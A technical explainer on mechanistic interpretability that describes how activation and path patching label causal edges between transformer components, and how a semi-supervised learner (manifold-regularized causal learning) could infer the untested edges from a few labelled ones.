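# Inferring untested causal edges between neural network components from a few activation-patching experiments

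## The task: a graph of network components with only some edges tested

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and their effects on one another. Researchers often present their findings as a graph, in which each node represents a part of the network and each arrow represents a claim that one part affects another. They can test an arrow with activation patching, in which they run the network, replace one part's output with another value, often one taken from a different input, and record what changes. But even a small language model has tens of thousands of candidate arrows, and finer-grained graphs have billions.

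Biologists who map how genes and proteins influence one another also have more pairs than experiments. Some statisticians who work with them use semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The tested pairs are the labelled examples, and a learner predicts whether one member influences the other in each remaining pair. Researchers could apply the same procedure to a neural network by patching a few pairs of components and inferring the remaining edges.

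### The transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream, from which all later heads and MLPs take their input.

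The stream is a sum, so the input to a late MLP is the embedded token plus the output of every earlier head and MLP, and the graph gets one arrow into that MLP from each of them. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, attach a matrix to each arrow. If component *i* writes to the stream through an output matrix W_O and component *j* reads from it through an input matrix W_I, the product W_I·W_O gives the directions in *i*'s output that *j* can read. A head has three input matrices, so it gets three arrows from each earlier component. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what it copies from them. The product describes the connection exactly only in models without normalisation layers. Ordinary transformers have these layers, which rescale the stream before each read by an amount that depends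 on the input.

A component here is any internal unit that a researcher chooses as a node: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a feature (a direction in the network's activations that tends to respond to one concept). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research uses, researchers usually choose the 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) adds the token input and the final output scores, for a total of 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges. A head in the twelfth layer has 144 predecessors (the input, plus thirteen components in each of the eleven earlier layers) and 432 incoming edges, three from each predecessor.

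### What an edge has to mean

An edge in this graph means that one component affects another by more than a stated threshold, on stated inputs and under a stated intervention. If an edge meant only that one component can reach another, the graph would contain almost every possible forward edge and would be the same for every behaviour.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes. The standard notation is do(). Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use it for the effect of a component on the network's output. In their example the network reads "The teacher", a component receives the value it would have had on "The teachers", and the effect is the resulting shift in the log probability of "are" against "is". With a later component's activation in place of the output, the same notation gives a test for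 an edge from *i* to *j*:

effect(*i* → *j*) = average over input pairs (x, x′) of ‖ aⱼ(x | do(aᵢ = aᵢ(x′))) − aⱼ(x) ‖

Here aⱼ(x) is the activation of *j* when the network runs on x. The pair gets the label "edge" if the effect exceeds a threshold τ, and "no edge" otherwise.

Much of the literature judges edges by their effect on the network's output instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts from the full graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted input and permanently deletes the edge if this moves the network's predictions away from the original ones by less than a threshold τ. The remaining edges form a circuit, a small subgraph that carries out a particular behaviour. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15",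 which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Each edge it keeps is a connection that matters to one behaviour. A component can change another one a great deal without changing the output, so labels for effects on the output should not be mixed with labels for effects on other components in the same training set.

The other stated conditions matter just as much. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that even with the weights fixed, the recovered graph changes with the patching rule, the output measure, the data and the estimator. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose correct circuits they knew in advance. It did badly with patches from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when the patches were zeros. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), circuits for different prompt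 templates overlapped little, even in models trained to have few nonzero weights, so a label obtained on one template may be wrong for another.

An edge can also stand for either a total or a direct effect. Take a chain of three components, A → B → C, with B = 2A and C = 3B. Raising A by one raises C by six, which is the total effect of A on C through all routes. The direct effect is the part that passes through no other component in the graph. Here it is zero, because A affects C only through B. A causal graph (a graph whose arrows stand for causal effects) of this chain has two arrows if they mean direct effects, and a third, A → C, if they mean total effects. Whether an effect is direct depends on which components are in the graph, so if a researcher leaves B out, the effect of A on C becomes direct.

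The same three components show why experiments are necessary. Suppose C is computed directly from A, as C = 6A, instead of from B. B is still twice A and C is still six times A on every input, so the observational data, meaning activations recorded with nothing patched, are identical to those from the chain. In this second network A is a confounder of B and C, a common cause that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. No amount of observational data on A, B and C can distinguish the two networks, but one patch to B can, because it changes C only in the chain.

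### How many pairs there are

The obvious way to label every edge by its effect on the output is to run the network once per edge. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that larger models have more edges and need more compute per run. GPT-2 small requires 32,000 runs per input pair, which is tedious but feasible.

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, however, and one head often takes part in several unrelated functions. Many researchers therefore prefer features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite an activation as a sparse sum of many learned directions:

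x = Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input (zero for most features), b is a constant and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, this error made up 1–15% of the variance, and they kept it in the graph as a separate node. Their network, Pythia-70M, has activation vectors of 512 numbers, and each dictionary has 64 times as many features, or 32,768. There are about 1.07 billion ordered pairs of features (32,768 × 32,768) between one dictionary and a later one, and Marks and colleagues trained three dictionaries per layer. At a thousand runs a second, testing each of the 1.07 billion pairs by its effect on the output would take twelve days for one pair of inputs and more than three years for a hundred pairs of inputs.

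This figure overstates the difficulty for one kind of edge. If the label depends on the later component's own activation, a single patch shows the total effect of one feature on every later feature. Filling in the whole table between two dictionaries then takes 32,768 patches rather than a billion, or about an hour at the same speed for a hundred input pairs. Testing every total effect is therefore feasible for a very small model. The case for prediction is stronger where each edge needs its own run, or where the network is large. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), SAEs reached models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and every run of such a model takes far more compute. Gradient methods can also estimate the effects of all edges from a handful of runs. These estimates are approximate, but a learner can use them as evidence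 about untested pairs.

Edges are also rare. If 68 of 32,000 possible edges are real, a thousand tests on randomly chosen pairs will find about two. A predictor that always predicted "no edge" would be right 99.8% of the time but would find none of the real edges, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a completed graph.

### The completion problem

*Causal Learning via Manifold Regularization* (Hill, Oates and colleagues, 2019) sets out the task in general form. The variables V = {1, …, p} are known, and a dataset D records their values. Each ordered pair (*i*, *j*) has a label y, which is +1 if *i* has a causal influence on *j* and −1 if it does not. Earlier experiments or background knowledge supply the labels for a subset L of the pairs. The remaining pairs form the unlabelled set U. Every pair, labelled or not, also has a description g(D) computed from the data, such as the joint distribution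 of the two variables. The learner uses the descriptions of all pairs and the labels in L to predict a label for each pair in U. The edges of the completed graph are the pairs whose known or predicted label is +1.

For a neural network, V is the set of components, D is a table of activations recorded over many inputs, and patching supplies the labels in L. A network is easier to study than a cell in some ways, because the researcher can record as many activations as storage allows, read the weights, and in principle test any pair. The order of computation also rules out many edges without a test, since a later component cannot affect an earlier one within one pass through a transformer. Hill and colleagues, by contrast, allow for cycles, which are common in biology.

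The same learner can predict direct or total effects, depending on which kind of label it receives. According to Hill and colleagues, the descriptions must carry enough information to separate the two classes. A description built only from the recorded values of two components does not carry enough to distinguish the chain from the common cause above. The learner also outputs only yes-or-no predictions, whereas a full causal model includes equations for calculating what a new intervention would do.

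### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no known published system labels some component pairs of a neural network by patching, trains on those labels together with the unlabelled pairs, and predicts that network's other edges. Hill and colleagues tried the full procedure on three biological datasets, some of which had effects that experiments could verify. Researchers have tried only parts of it on neural networks.

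Several groups have fitted graphs to recorded activations without using any tested edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, which applies sparse regression to activations and SAE features of GPT-2 small. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) fits a system of linear equations to the 64 most active features at one layer of GPT-2 Medium. In the fitted equations, setting features with many outgoing arrows to zero had over five times the effect of doing the same to randomly chosen features. No feature was set to zero in GPT-2 itself, so this result describes only the fit. All 64 features also come from the same layer, and no step of the network's computation leads from one to another. The arrows between them can therefore represent statistical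 dependence, but not edges in the sense used here.

Other methods learn from a limited number of interventions, but they predict effects on the output and do not infer the edges between components. COAR, from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), disables random sets of components and fits a regression that predicts the output for other sets. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds interactions between attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 evaluations to find which of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B matter most for mathematics. Its success depends on only a few heads mattering. Edges are at least as sparse, so there is some reason to hope that they can also be inferred from few experiments.

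Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, come closer to predicting edges on a real network. They patched positions in GPT-2 small's residual stream one at a time and correlated the results across prompts. They shortlisted the most strongly correlated pairs, then tested them on new prompts by patching both members of each pair. Shortlisted pairs had an average influence score of 0.373, against 0.122 for random pairs. Patching single positions therefore gives some information about untested pairs, at least in this pilot with 50 pairs per group. However, they chose the shortlist by a fixed rule and did not use the test results to revise it.

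Two further systems learn about edges on some tasks or networks and apply what they learn to others. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's graph on twelve behaviours, then applied it unchanged to seven new ones, where it recovered most or all of the components identified in earlier studies. The program still runs the network after each cut. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that takes a graph as its input, on 25 pairs of a small transformer and a task. The correct circuits were known because the transformers had been built around them. On 16 unseen pairs, a true edge outscored a false one roughly 95% of the time in the median case, but this measure overstates accuracy when true edges are rare. When Tan and colleagues allowed the predicted circuit no more edges than the real one, the median share of correct edges in it was 53%, against 71% for ACDC. Their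 method also learns from complete circuits in other networks, whereas the completion problem starts from a few tested edges in the network of interest.

The prediction step is also unsolved in biology, where researchers have given it more attention. With Perturb-seq, biologists alter one gene at a time and measure how all the others respond, much as patching one component shows how every later component responds. *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025) tested statistical, graph-based and language-based methods on genes that no experiment in their training data had altered, and judged the task "still far from solved".

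## How activation patching labels an edge

A learner predicts untested edges from the labels of tested ones, and each label comes from a patching experiment. Some of the researcher's choices in that experiment can change the label from edge to non-edge.

### From two prompts to one label

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this behaviour, known as indirect object identification (IOI), to a circuit of attention heads. Late in the circuit, name mover heads attend to one of the names and copy it to the output. Earlier, S-inhibition heads write a signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name, John.

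Suppose a researcher wants to test for an edge from an S-inhibition head *i* to a name mover head *j*. The sentence above is the clean prompt. The researcher also needs a corrupted prompt, which has the same length but a different answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives one, because the right answer is then John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs:

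1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the readout, the number that the patch might change.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the activation of *i* with the saved clean value, let every later component recompute, and record the readout.

Zhang and Nanda take the readout from the network's output. They recommend the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". For an edge between two components, the readout has to come from *j* instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest the attention that a name mover head pays to the indirect object, or the activation of an SAE feature. Whatever the readout *m*, the usual score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch closes:

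score = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Zhang and Nanda found that name mover heads give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average on clean prompts. If the attention to "Mary" fell to 0.08 on the corrupted prompt and the patch raised it to 0.33, the patch would have restored 0.25 of the 0.50 lost, for a score of 0.5. The researcher averages the score over many prompt pairs and labels the pair of heads "edge" if the average exceeds the threshold τ.

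The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted readouts are nearly equal, because its denominator is then close to zero. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) discards prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted logit differences are less than 0.5 apart. Its scores therefore describe only the prompts on which the corruption clearly changed the readout.

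No theory sets the threshold. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads, so a head's label depends on which other heads are in the scan. Under this rule, they detected at most one of the three main name mover heads, whether they measured probability or logit difference.

### Patching a component and patching a connection

In the third run every component after *i* recomputes, so the change in *j* includes whatever reached it through other components. The label is for a total effect. To test the direct connection, the researcher uses path patching, which changes the signal from *i* only where *j* reads it. Barez and colleagues define the effect of one connection on the output as

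s_ij(x) = M(x) − M(x | do(e_ij = e_ij(x′)))

Here e_ij is the copy of *i*'s output that *j* receives, x′ is the other prompt, and M is a measure of the network's output, such as the logit difference. Since the residual stream is a sum, the patch subtracts *i*'s original output from *j*'s input and adds *i*'s output on x′. All other components still receive *i*'s original output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the difference with a network of two layers, each of which adds its output to its input:

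G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The term f₀(x) occurs twice because it feeds both the second layer and the output directly. Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = 3z, with x = 1 and x′ = 0. The normal output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching the whole component f₀ replaces both occurrences and lowers the output by 8. Patching only the connection from f₀ to f₁ replaces just the occurrence that f₁ reads and lowers the output by 6, leaving the 2 that f₀ adds directly to the output unchanged.

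With more layers, the signal can also reach *j* through components in between, and the researcher has to block those routes. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* takes four runs. The first two record activations on the original prompt and on a new one. The third run uses the original prompt but gives the sender its value from the new prompt and holds every other head at its original value. The program saves what the receiver would have computed from this altered input. The fourth run is normal except that the receiver is set to that saved value. The study measured the resulting logit difference, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. MLPs recompute in the third run, so a signal that passes from one head to another through an MLP still counts as direct. This is consistent if the graph contains only heads, but it gives the wrong labels if MLPs are also nodes.

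Nguyen and colleagues use the same steps but let the other components recompute, and call the result total-effect path patching. A high score means the sender affects the output through the receiver, perhaps with several components in between. They warn that the score also depends on how strongly the receiver affects the output, so pairs with strong receivers tend to score higher. Their arrows look like those in the IOI study's diagram but represent total effects.

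### Rows and cells

The labels form a table with one row for each sender and one column for each receiver. One patched run fills a whole row if the label is the sender's total effect on each receiver, read at the receiver, but only one cell if the label is a connection's effect on the output. For GPT-2 small, measuring all the total effects takes 156 patched runs per prompt pair (one for each head and MLP), while measuring every connection's effect takes about 32,000.

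*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes how Ihor Kendiukhov labelled rows on a large scale in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. The program runs the network on a cell, sets one SAE feature to zero, continues the run, and compares every feature in the later layers with its normal value. After many cells, it computes Cohen's d for each pair of zeroed and later features, which is the average change in the later feature divided by the standard deviation of that change. A pair counts as an edge if d exceeds 0.5 in either direction and the later feature changes in the same direction in more than 70% of cells. Even very small changes can meet these thresholds if they are regular, so "edge" here means a consistent effect, not necessarily a large one.

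Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied this to all 4,065 active features of one layer and recorded the features of three later layers. The experiment took 17.7 hours with 20 cells per feature and produced 1,393,850 edges. Each later layer has roughly 4,600 features, so the table has about 56 million entries, of which about 2.5% became edges. At the same speed, a separate run for every entry would have taken about 28 years.

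Measuring direct effects does not always require a separate run for each sender-receiver pair. In the third run of the IOI procedure, the program can save what every receiver would have computed. If the label depends on the receivers' own activations, this run fills a whole row, which holds one sender's direct effects on all receivers. If the label depends on the output, the fourth run, which carries one receiver's change to the output, must be repeated for every pair. Inference can therefore save runs for individual pairs only when the label measures an effect on the output. For effects on other components, it can at best save the runs for whole rows, so the learner has to predict the edges of senders that no experiment has patched.

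### ACDC, the exhaustive procedure of 2023

ACDC, the pruning algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests connections one by one. If G is the full network and H is what remains of the graph when ACDC reaches an edge, it deletes that edge when

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. In the task with the years of a war, ACDC kept the 68 edges, out of 32,000, whose removal would have raised D by at least τ.

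The divergence may rise by almost τ at each deletion, and these small increases can add up over thousands of deletions. Each decision also depends on which edges ACDC has already removed, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments, the order in which it visited the incoming edges changed the result. A "no edge" label from ACDC therefore means that the connection was dispensable after other edges had been removed, whereas path patching tests the connection in the intact network.

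Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's output with circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand or built into the network. ACDC scored 0.596 on average over five tasks, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of edges scores 1. A method that learns by gradient descent which parts to keep scored 0.692. Many researchers have since turned to attribution patching, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as a gradient approximation to this exhaustive testing.

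### How the set-up changes the label

The researcher can replace an activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another input (resampling). Suppose *i* outputs 5 on every input and *j* adds 1 to it. Replacing 5 with zero changes *j*, so the pair gets an edge. The average and the resampled value are both 5, so using either one produces no edge. Suppose instead that *i* outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the rest, and *j* squares it. Resampling never changes *j*, so it produces no edge. The average is zero, which changes *j* from 1 to 0 and produces an edge, although *i* never outputs zero on a real input. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer values from another prompt, partly because they tend to disturb the network less.

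The strength of the intervention also affects which edges appear. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested five public pairs of SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Setting one earlier feature to zero changed which later features were active in 74–89% of cases, while reducing it by a tenth did so in only 19–25%. If an edge means that one feature can switch another on or off, most of the edges that appear when a feature is set to zero would be missing when it is reduced by a tenth.

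With resampling, the label also depends on how the two prompts differ. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patches from "The Louvre is in" affect components that handle the landmark, while patches from an Italian translation affect those that handle the language. If the patch has no effect, the researcher learns only that the connection carries nothing relevant about the difference between these two prompts.

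Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its key tokens instead of replacing them. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on the IOI task, using probability as the readout. With replaced tokens, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two heads that spot repeated names. With noise, they detected two S-inhibition heads and one of the repeated-name heads. Noise also gave one helpful head a harmful effect, probably because it pushes the network into states that ordinary prompts do not produce.

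Changing only the readout can have the same result. The IOI circuit has two negative name mover heads, which lower the right answer's logit. With the same replaced tokens, Zhang and Nanda detected one of these heads when they measured probability and both when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that probability is a distorted scale, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the network will shrink the difference and look like a partial recovery.

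Finally, the same pair can get opposite labels depending on the direction of the patch. The three runs above use denoising, which inserts a clean value into a corrupted run. Noising inserts a corrupted value into a clean run. Suppose *j* is active only if both A and B are. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but noising A switches *j* off. If either A or B is enough to activate *j*, the results are reversed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines when patches to single heads could reveal such interactions.

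### How many prompts a label needs

Even with every choice fixed, an edge's score varies from one prompt pair to the next. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found wide variation across prompts. The network is deterministic, so this variation comes entirely from the choice of prompts. They conclude that an edge's score is an estimate of an average over all prompts of the relevant kind, and that researchers should report its uncertainty.

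Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to do so. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then limits the score to the range from 0 to 1. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured average lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

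For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05), this gives log(40)/0.005, or 738 runs. If τ is 0.10 and the measured average is 0.20, the true value lies between 0.15 and 0.25, so the label is "edge". If the measured average is 0.12, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.17, which includes τ, so the label is undecided. Halving the margin requires four times as many runs.

Clipping negative scores to zero can misrepresent the effect of a single edge. An edge that raises the readout by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the others has an average effect of zero, but its clipped scores average 0.1. An edge that always lowers the readout scores zero, as if there were no edge. A researcher who cares about such edges could rescale the scores from a wider range, or measure the size of the change regardless of its direction.

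Hoeffding's formula requires the researcher to fix the number of runs in advance, because each look at the results along the way is another chance to be misled into stopping. A confidence sequence lets the researcher stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, and the probability that they all contain the true value is at least 1 − δ. Asiaee's simplest version gives the nth interval an error allowance of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), so the allowances add up to δ. This version needs about 4,170 runs to reach the margin that Hoeffding's formula reaches with 738.

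Most of these runs are needed because the method assumes that scores could vary as much as their range permits. Betting sequences adapt to the variation that actually occurs. For each candidate average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each run, bets that the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ units, which is 20 for 95% confidence. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached that amount. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches it quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, betting sequences reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

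Some of these experiments used GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads to its clean activations recovered 97% of the gap in logit difference. Confirming a recovery of at least 90% took 102 runs with betting sequences and 1,875 with the simpler sequence. Confirming at least 95% took 357 runs with betting sequences, while 2,000 runs were not enough with the simpler one. A circuit of seven heads recovered 95.9%, and because this is close to 95%, confirming that level took 1,545 runs. Edges whose effects lie near τ will take many runs to label for the same reason.

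Asiaee ran all of these tests on sets of heads that recover most of the behaviour and did not test single edges. Most edges have scores close to zero on every prompt, so betting should confirm a "no edge" label with little compute. It should help less with the edges that Méloux and colleagues found to vary widely.

Asiaee also tried adaptive sampling, which concentrates on interventions that seem likely to fail. Each result is weighted by the intervention's intended probability divided by its actual one, so that the average still refers to the original mix of interventions. In an image classifier, plain random sampling needed the fewest runs. Showing that a poor simplification of the network was poor took a median of 88 runs with random sampling, 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures and 201 with a fixed preference. Confirming that a good simplification was good took medians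 of 1,217, 3,800 and 1,708 runs, respectively. A test of one edge uses the same intervention every time, so there are no other interventions to sample, and random prompts are the natural choice.

### Testing thousands of edges together

A 5% chance of error is tolerable when testing one edge but too high when testing every edge in a graph. If 68 of 32,000 edges are real and each of the others has a 5% chance of passing the test by accident, the researcher will mislabel about 1,600 of them as real, and at least 96% of the "edge" labels will be wrong.

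The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of edges tested so that the chance of any error across all of them stays below δ. Under Hoeffding's formula, the number of runs needed per edge then grows only logarithmically with the number of edges tested. The table assumes a margin of 0.05, an overall δ of 0.05 and a thousand runs per second.

| Edges tested together | Runs per edge | Total, if each edge needs its own runs | Time |
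|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 738 | under a second |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 2.1 million | 35 minutes |
| 32,000 (GPT-2 small) | 2,813 | 90 million | 25 hours |
| 1.07 billion (two SAE dictionaries) | 4,897 | 5.3 trillion | 167 years |

If one run labels a whole row, the last case needs only 4,897 runs for each of the 32,768 senders, which would take about 45 hours in total. So for a model as small as GPT-2, labelling a thousand edges and inferring the others would save about a day.

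Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer shows why the correction matters. With 20 cells per feature, a pair with no average effect would still exceed d = 0.5 in just under 4% of cases if its changes were normally distributed, which is more than the 2.5% of pairs that became edges. The rule about consistent direction removes some of these false positives, and a feature that is inactive in both runs cannot produce one, so the number of false edges is unknown. With 200 cells per feature, as in the earlier study, such false positives would be extremely rare.

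The Bonferroni correction may be stricter than training a learner requires. The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong labels among the pairs declared to be edges. Asiaee recommends this for scans of many components and names a method that works with confidence sequences, but leaves its use to future work. Pairs whose intervals still include τ when the budget runs out can stay unlabelled if the learner is semi-supervised.

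## How a semi-supervised learner labels the untested edges

Once patching has labelled some edges, a learner has to label the rest. Hill and colleagues developed manifold-regularized causal learning (MRCL) to do this for genes and proteins. MRCL compares the recorded values of different pairs, and gives an untested pair a high score if its values look like those of known edges and a low score if they look like those of known non-edges. Researchers have tested MRCL and its successors on biological and simulated data, so any conclusion about neural networks is an inference from those results.

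### From a pair to a histogram

MRCL classifies ordered pairs of variables, so a set of 50 genes gives it 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, including each gene paired with itself. To describe the pair (*i*, *j*), the program rescales both variables to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then makes a scatter plot with one point per recorded sample, placed according to the sample's values of *i* and *j*. It limits the plot to the range from −3 to 3 on each axis, divides it into 900 squares with sides of 0.2, and counts the points in each square to get a histogram of the pair's joint distribution. It then compresses the 900 counts into 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of counts that vary most from pair to pair.

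Hill and colleagues chose histograms for speed, since reading a value from one takes a single step. A smoother estimate of the distribution would be more accurate for the same number of samples, but computing its value at a point takes longer the more samples there are.

The scatter plot for the pair (*j*, *i*) is the plot for (*i*, *j*) with the axes swapped, so the learner can tell the two directions apart only if the swap changes the plot. If *j* is the square of *i*, the swap turns an upright parabola on its side. If both variables are normally distributed and depend on each other linearly, the two plots look the same and both directions get the same score. This ambiguity matters less in a transformer, where the order of computation already fixes the direction of every possible edge.

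### How known labels spread to untested pairs

The program measures the distance *d* between two pairs as the ordinary Euclidean distance between their descriptions, and converts it into a similarity:

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for pairs with identical descriptions, 0.61 for pairs a distance of σ apart, and 0.01 for pairs 3σ apart. Hill and colleagues set σ to the average distance between a pair and its 50 nearest neighbours, so each pair is noticeably similar to only a limited group of others.

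MRCL then looks for a function *f* that gives every pair a score, where a positive score means "edge". It chooses the function that minimises

(1/m_L) Σ (y_k − f_k)² + (λ₁/2m) Σ w_kl (f_k − f_l)² + λ₂‖f‖²

Here m is the total number of pairs, m_L is the number of tested pairs, and y_k is the label of tested pair *k*, which is +1 for an edge and −1 for a non-edge. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

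The fitting term, (y_k − f_k)², covers only the tested pairs and keeps their scores close to their labels. Squared error is an odd choice for a yes-or-no question because it penalizes a score of 3 for a known edge as much as a score of −1, which has the wrong sign. Hill and colleagues chose it because it lets the program find the best function by solving one system of linear equations.

The smoothness term, w_kl (f_k − f_l)², applies to any two pairs, tested or not. It is large when similar pairs get different scores, and close to zero for dissimilar pairs whatever their scores. Through this term, the labels of tested pairs influence the scores of untested ones. The word "manifold" in the method's name refers to the assumption behind the term, which is that the descriptions lie on a curved surface with few dimensions (a manifold) and that labels change slowly along it. If W is the matrix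 of similarities and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the smoothness term is λ₁fᵀLf/m, where L = D − W is the graph Laplacian. The technique is therefore known as Laplacian-regularized least squares.

The last term, ‖f‖², penalises functions that vary sharply. MRCL builds *f* as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each pair, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights and the overlap between bumps. Without the penalty, many functions might fit a small set of labels equally well.

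Suppose an untested pair has a similarity of 0.9 to a known edge and 0.2 to a known non-edge. To simplify, keep only the smoothness term and hold the scores of the two tested pairs at +1 and −1. The score *f* of the untested pair then minimises 0.9(f − 1)² + 0.2(f + 1)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.64

The score is positive, so the prediction is "edge". It is simply the average of the two labels, weighted by similarity.

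A second untested pair shows what unlabelled data can add. Suppose it lies halfway between the known edge and the known non-edge, with a similarity of 0.53 to each. On its own it would get a score of zero, which is no prediction at all. But suppose it also has a similarity of 0.80 to the first untested pair. Each untested score must now be the weighted average of all its neighbours' scores:

f₁ = (0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8f₂) / 1.9 and f₂ = (0.53 − 0.53 + 0.8f₁) / 1.86

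The solution is f₁ ≈ 0.45 and f₂ ≈ 0.19. The first pair has no label, but it breaks the tie by connecting the second pair to the known edge.

The sign of the score is less useful when non-edges greatly outnumber edges. If the first pair had a similarity of 0.9 to one known edge and 0.2 to each of ten known non-edges, its score would be (0.9 − 2.0)/2.9, or −0.38, even though the tested pair most like it is an edge. A researcher can still rank the untested pairs by score and patch the ones at the top. Hill and colleagues also judged MRCL by how it ranked pairs, not by the signs.

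### When the predictions should be accurate

Hill and colleagues proved that MRCL is consistent, meaning that as the number of tested pairs grows, its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could reach with the same descriptions. That rate may be well above zero, so the result is useful only if the label is predictable from the description. In the earlier example with three components, B and C have the same scatter plot whether B affects C or A drives both. If half of the pairs with a given histogram are edges and half are not, no classifier can do better on them than a coin toss, however many labels it has.

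The theorem also places two conditions on the average label of all pairs with a given description, which runs from −1 (never an edge) to +1 (always an edge). Similar descriptions must have similar averages, and only a few descriptions can have an average close to zero. The more smoothly the average varies and the fewer descriptions have an average close to zero, the faster the error falls as labels accumulate.

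The proof also assumes that each pair is an independent draw from the same distribution. Pairs from a single system are not independent, because they share members. In a set of 50 genes, each gene belongs to 99 of the 2,500 ordered pairs, so the pairs contain less information than 2,500 unrelated examples would. The labeled pairs must be a representative sample as well. If a researcher patches only the components that look important, the tested pairs may differ systematically from the untested ones.

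Hill and colleagues leave open which kinds of system meet these conditions. In practice, they hide some of the known labels from the learner and measure how well it predicts them. This test is easier in a neural network than in a cell, because the researcher can patch more pairs if the estimate of the learner's accuracy is too uncertain.

### Tests on genes and proteins

Hill and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen edge gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-edge. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

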